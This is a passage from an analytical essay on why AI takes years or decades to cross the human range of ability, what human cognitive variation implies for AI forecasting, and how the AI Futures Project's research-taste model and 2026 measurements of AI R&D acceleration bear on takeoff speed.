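If this is right, people should differ widely at tasks that are new to our species and much less at tasks that brains evolved to do. AI's quick crossing of the human range in image recognition fits this. Alexander himself raised driving as a counterexample, because it consists of recognising objects and moving among them, yet self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best. Several cars completed a mock city course in a US government competition in 2007, but Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, couldn't report far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers until well into the 2020s. Mathematical research is the opposite counterexample, because it is at least as unnatural as chess, yet AI crossed most of the human range in a few years. The explanation may be right about why people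 differ so much at chess, but it doesn't predict crossing times well.

A commenter on Alexander's essay offered a simpler explanation, that chess programs improved slowly because of how they searched. Early programs looked at every possible sequence of moves up to a certain depth. If each position allows about 30 moves, looking one move further takes 30 times as much computing. With computing power doubling every two years, that is nearly ten years of progress for a single extra move. Better search methods shorten the wait by skipping most of the sequences, but exponential growth in computing still adds depth only at a steady rate. Human experts instead learn which moves are worth considering, and AlphaGo made its leap when it learned something similar. On this account, the early crossings were slow because the method was inefficient, which fits the faster crossings since.

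Alexander replied that this made the pattern even more puzzling, because it was strange that checking millions of moves and having good judgement should so often work about equally well. His third explanation has the same difficulty. It is that computers may be far above people in some parts of a task and far below them in others, with an average somewhere in the human range. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any person and never gets lost, but may cope badly with ice or with an animal running into the road.

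Averaging can slow a crossing. Suppose driving depends equally on ten skills, and people's averages across the ten lie between 30 and 70 out of 100. An AI system starts at zero in all ten, and every two years it jumps from 0 to 100 in one of them. Its average will take eight years to rise from 30 to 70, even though it crosses the human range in each skill instantly. But the crossing is slow only because people's averages cover so much of the scale. If they lay between 52 and 58, a single jump would take the system from below everyone to above everyone. Averaging therefore can't explain by itself why machines spend so long in the human range, and Alexander was right to find it unsatisfying.

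Another commenter gives a more convincing answer to the puzzle, which is that we compare people with computers only at tasks where both have a chance. Nobody organises a contest between a person and a computer at compiling spreadsheets, and in 2017 nobody would have organised one at political persuasion. The usual lists also leave out arithmetic, at which electronic computers were faster than any person almost from the start. A list of contests will therefore contain too many tasks in which AI spent a long time near the human level, because those tasks stay interesting for years.

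Alexander uses brain sizes to support his last explanation, that people stand far enough above other animals to leave room for huge differences among themselves. Brains in a sample of 46 men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzee brains range from about 275 to 500. The difference between the largest and smallest human brains (450) is not much smaller than the difference between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee brain (550). As ratios, the largest human brain is 1.4 times the size of the smallest, which is 2.1 times the size of the largest chimpanzee brain.

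He also compares human intelligence to the size of whales. Two kinds of blue whale, he writes, differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. This holds for absolute differences, but in relative terms an elephant is more than a billion billion times as heavy as a bacterium, while one blue whale isn't even twice as heavy as another. The comparison shows that huge animals can differ by huge absolute amounts, but not whether absolute or relative differences are the better way to measure minds. The explanation also predicts that AI will cross the human range slowly wherever progress is steady. It fit the evidence of 2017 well, but needs an extra assumption about accelerating effort to fit mathematics and programming.

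### Why there is no single crossing date

AI abilities are much more uneven than these dates suggest, which all depend on treating an ability as one thing that AI either has or lacks at the human level. In April 2025, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* gave the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write computer programs and speak dozens of languages. But when asked for exactly 269 words, it produced 401, and it needed hundreds of hours to finish a Pokémon game meant for children. No person has that combination of abilities. The essay concludes that people and AI can't be placed on the same one-dimensional scale.

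Commenters replied that such examples go out of date quickly. One of them gave the 269-word task to o3, which OpenAI released the day after the essay appeared, and it got the number right. Another pointed out that language models process text in chunks that don't match words, so counting words is harder for them than it looks. These are good reasons not to treat any particular failure as permanent, but AI abilities are still uneven, because new gaps can appear as old ones close. Williams, writing after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, thought AI might still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

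Even within one task, the date when AI crosses the human range can be unclear because AI's abilities are uneven. In StarCraft, an AI allowed to give commands faster than any human can will beat professionals earlier than one limited to human speed, and the game's rules don't determine which comparison is fair. In chess, people found strategies that exploited computers' weaknesses long after 1997, and for years a person and a program together could beat either alone. The top of the human range also changes. Carlsen has called DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero his hero, and AI Impacts suspects that the human record would be lower if players had not learned from machines.

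AI has matched or passed the best people at different tasks many years apart. It caught up with them at draughts in 1994, passed them at chess in 2006 and passed them at Go in 2017, each time with a program that could only play that game. Language models have many abilities, which might bring the dates for different tasks closer together. One commenter on the 2025 essay expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. In that case, a single line would still be a reasonable picture of the overall rise, though it would not show when AI passed people at each task.

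## What each source of variation would imply for AI progress

AI took decades to cross the human range in chess and a few years in mathematics, so the width of the range is a poor guide to how quickly AI will cross it. AI Impacts suggests that knowing why people differ could support stronger conclusions about AI progress, and gives a few examples. Each conclusion also requires an assumption about how machines resemble brains.

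| If most of the spread came from | A forecaster could infer that | Provided that |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to a shared design | Very little follows about improving the design | The harm from a defect is unrelated to how hard improvement is |
| Brain size | Larger systems think better | Enlarging a network works like enlarging a brain |
| Energy spent on thinking | More computing per problem gives better answers | Machines can put extra computing to good use |
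| Practice and schooling | Better training data and methods bring large gains | Machines learn from experience much as people do |
| Recent changes in brain design | Better designs are easy to find | Engineers can find improvements as readily as evolution does |

### Damage and recent improvements

Grace's rocket car analogy explains the first row, since repairing a broken copy differs from inventing a better model. Damage would matter more if a company built its AI from the human blueprint. Software copies exactly, so the first working version would have no random defects and might outperform nearly all people. Today's AI models don't follow that blueprint, so this has little bearing on them.

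Variation from new improvements would be better news for a forecaster who hopes for easy progress. People differ in a helpful gene variant only while it is spreading. If each copy gives its carrier 1% more offspring, the odds of finding the variant at that place in the genome grow by about 1% per generation, and it takes about 920 generations, or some 26,000 years, to go from a frequency of 1% to 99%.

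Common genetic variants typically shift IQ by less than 1.5 points. A variant that adds 1.5 points per copy contributes the most variance when half of all copies of the gene are the new version, and even then it contributes only 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.5², or about 1.1, of the total variance of 225. At least 100 such improvements would have to be spreading at once to explain half of the variance. Finding that many would be good evidence that evolution could still easily improve the brain. Geneticists have found hundreds of variants linked to test scores, but they don't know how many are recent improvements, and most of them probably adjust existing machinery.

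Even 100 improvements would be hard to translate into engineering time. Evolution acts on unplanned changes in millions of people at once, while engineers can plan their changes but test far fewer designs. An improvement to nerve cells may also have no counterpart in a computer chip.

### Brain size and energy

In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. In 2019, Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 among 13,608 UK Biobank participants. The test used in that study has a reliability of about 0.6, and correcting for this raises the correlation to 0.19 / √0.6, or about 0.25. Brain size is thus associated with about 6% of the variance in IQ, somewhat less than Shulman's correlation of 0.3 would imply, so it can't explain most of the differences in IQ.

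Larger brains could bring a useful return even though brain size correlates only weakly with IQ, because people's brains don't differ much in size. One SD of brain size is about 10%, and at a correlation of 0.24 it goes with 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 IQ points. Doubling brain size takes 7.3 successive 10% increases, which would add 26 points at the same rate.

That figure could easily be wrong. Good childhood nutrition might enlarge the brain and raise IQ separately, in which case size itself contributes less than the correlation suggests. Men's brains are about 10% larger than women's on average, with little or no difference in average IQ, so volume alone can't be what matters. Almost nobody is more than 3 SD above average in brain size, so we have no data on brains 7 SD above average.

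Researchers can now measure how size affects AI models directly, without inferring it from differences between people. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and reported in 2020 that doubling the number of parameters cut prediction error by about 5%, as long as the models had enough data and training. Developers can repeat the experiment whenever they change the design, but it doesn't measure how much a 5% cut in prediction error improves useful abilities.

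Energy is harder to study in people. Concentrating on a difficult problem raises the brain's energy use by only a few per cent, so nobody can compare ordinary thinking with thinking at ten times the power. In Haier's brain scans, better puzzle-solvers used less glucose. This doesn't show that extra energy would be wasted, because an efficient brain might do still better with more of it.

### Practice and schooling

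Practice and schooling seem to explain only part of the spread in cognitive performance. If learned skill explained most of it, the same brain could go from the bottom of the range to the top through training alone. AI developers would then have stronger reason to expect large gains from better data and teaching methods without a new design.

Machines could gain much more from practice than people can. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days in 2017. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. Once one copy of a program has learned a skill, its owner can also give that skill to every other copy. So a machine that starts late could catch up within days, while a person who starts at forty may never catch up with one who started at five.

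This works where practice is quick and a computer can score the result, but not for skills like running a hospital, where ten years of experience can't be compressed into a weekend. AI models also don't reliably learn on the job as people do. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* reports that when Benjamin Ou and Greg Burnham had frontier models play the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times, the models did not improve and scored far below expert humans. Human learning curves are therefore a bad guide to what a model will gain from experience after training.

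### Forecasts from differences between researchers

Some forecasters use differences in people's cognitive performance without first establishing what causes them. The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, does this in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model predicts when AI will fully automate coding, when it will match the best human researcher, and how fast it will improve after that. The later stages depend on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

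The model's scale for taste comes from people. A median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 SD higher, originally had a taste of 3.7, which means getting as much from one experiment as the median researcher gets from 3.7. The model treats each SD as multiplying taste by the same amount:

taste = 3.7^(SDs above the median / 3.1)

Each SD therefore multiplies research taste by about 1.5. As AI improves, it moves up this scale and past the best person. The model uses the same scale to define superintelligence, whose gap over the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. This puts superintelligence 9.3 SDs above the median in research taste.

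| SDs above the median | Taste if the top researcher has 2 | Taste if 3.7 | Taste if 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (top researcher) | 2 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 6.2 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 9.3 | 8 | 51 | 64 |

Small differences in estimates of human variation can therefore lead to large differences in predictions about AI. The choice of scale affects these predictions as much. If each equal step added a fixed amount to taste instead of multiplying it, an AI at 9.3 SD would have a taste of 3.7 + 2 × 2.7, or about 9, rather than 51. The model also caps taste, which slows growth at very high levels. A survey with only 12 responses suggested that multiplication is about right between the median and the top researcher, but it couldn't test whether this holds beyond that range.

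Better taste then speeds up progress, because in the model a company's research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which the company can run experiments. Meanwhile ideas become harder to find, so each improvement needs more effort than the last. AI's capability is measured by the computing power that today's methods would need to match it. Suppose that each time capability doubles, taste doubles *m* times, and the effort needed for the next doubling is the effort needed for the last one, doubled β times. If nothing else changes, each doubling takes 2^(β − *m*) times as long as the one before.

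With *m* at 0.5 and β at 0.4, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating until it nears a limit. If the top researcher has a taste of 2 rather than 4, and AI still improves by the same number of human SDs, each SD adds half as many doublings of taste. This lowers *m* to 0.25, and each doubling then takes 11% longer than the last. In this model, whether AI can set off an intelligence explosion by improving its own taste can depend on how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's.

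### What the gap between researchers measures

The multiplier is a judgement, although it is now informed by evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, raised his estimate from 3.7 to 4 because of P-Zero Research's forthcoming study of research taste. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo was already using 4, and Brendan Halstead uses 4.35.

Large differences in researchers' pay don't necessarily reflect equally large differences in quality. Ho (2026), in *The economics of superstar AI researchers*, estimates that the highest-paid researchers at leading AI companies earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and perhaps more than a hundred times as much as a postdoc. He argues that small differences in quality can produce these pay gaps when one person's work reaches a huge market and several weaker people can't replace a stronger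 one. Similarly, Usain Bolt won the 2012 Olympic 100 metres by only 0.12 seconds, but few people can name the silver medallist.

Ho illustrates the second condition with a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them, and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same insights. The superstar is therefore worth a great deal to the company despite being only 1.5 times as good. If pay gaps mostly arise this way, simulating top researchers would speed up AI research much less than one would expect from their salaries. Ho adds that top researchers may also earn more because they manage teams or know trade secrets, and that he knows of no good way to measure researcher quality.

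His example also implies a ceiling on what a more capable AI could learn from a fixed set of experiments. If each step up the scale multiplied insights by 1.5, a researcher four steps above the very good one would get insights from all ten experiments, and a fifth step could add nothing. A better researcher could raise the ceiling by designing more informative experiments, but how far depends on the subject, and a survey of human researchers can't measure that.

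*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. It offers this as a reason to think that AI's total research effort could grow much faster once developers make AI smarter instead of just running more copies.

Most of the differences that the comparison attributes to brain size and education have other causes. The correlation between brain size and IQ is 0.24, so someone with a brain 3 SD larger than average would be expected to have an IQ only about 11 points above average. Shockley's hurdles show how small advantages can multiply into a large gap in output. Small advantages should multiply in the same way for machines that carry out all the steps of research.

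A forecaster also needs to know why the top researcher has better taste. If it comes from seeing how thousands of experiments turned out, an AI may need a similar record to learn from, and some of what it learns will go out of date as the field moves on. If it comes from faster or deeper thinking, more computing power might be enough. A multiplier of 4 should lead to different forecasts in the two cases, but the AI Futures Project's formula gives the same result for both.

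### Direct measurements in 2026

Developers can now test some of this on AI models instead of people. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, on tasks where the researchers could check the answer. This compares one model with humans, but it doesn't show how much faster research would go with a model that had better taste.

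The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures progress more broadly. It combines results from many benchmarks to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, much as chess ratings combine results against many opponents. It can therefore compare models tested on different benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, higher than an earlier trend predicted. In its update, the AI Futures Project estimates that the index is growing by about 15 points a year.

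From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data to see whether the company's AI progress was accelerating. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

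Access to unreleased models helped reveal this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could conclude that there had been a single jump, followed by progress at the old pace. He also recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. No study of how people differ could have settled that disagreement about the pace of AI progress.

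METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have improved at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without that help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Outsiders can't examine the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration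 at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). But even 1.4 would be a substantial speed-up, and all these figures come from AI systems rather than from an analogy with people.

The AI Futures Project has itself moved towards direct trends for the first stage of its forecast. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI's help. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, expects the amount above 1 to double every five months, and thinks full automation of coding corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

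The starting point matters here too. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study that probably underestimated the benefit, as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04 would take 8.9 doublings, or nearly four years. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by timing programmers, but they have no similar way to test what happens 9.3 SD above the median researcher.

### What higher scores would achieve

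Direct trends are the better evidence for how fast AI is improving, whether progress is speeding up, and how models compare with people on a given task. They are weaker evidence of what the improvements are worth. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

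Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder as models improve. Once models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, their scores can barely rise even if their abilities improve. Harder tasks take skilled people days or weeks, so measuring human performance on them costs more.

Revenue is one way to relate scores to real-world effects. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. Its forecasters point out that revenue also depends on other things, such as how much computing a company devotes to serving customers. The relation also can't hold for long in today's economy. After another 55 points, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would reach $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. At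 15 points a year, that would take less than four years.

The hardest question is how much an intelligence beyond the human range could do that people can't. Chess programs kept winning more as they became much stronger than Magnus Carlsen, but even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a careful child. Research could resemble chess if it is short of good ideas, or noughts and crosses if it is short of experiments, materials and time. Differences between people offer some evidence of how much extra intelligence helps, up to the level of the best researchers, but luck, experience and reputation also affect researchers' results. Neither these differences nor a rising index of AI capability shows at what point more intelligence would add little.

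A company could begin to find out whether greater intelligence still helps AI research by giving several generations of its models the same research problems and computing budget, and comparing how much each one improves the next system. If each generation produced a larger improvement than the last, greater intelligence would still be helping at that level. If the improvements levelled off while benchmark scores kept rising, something other than intelligence would be limiting research.
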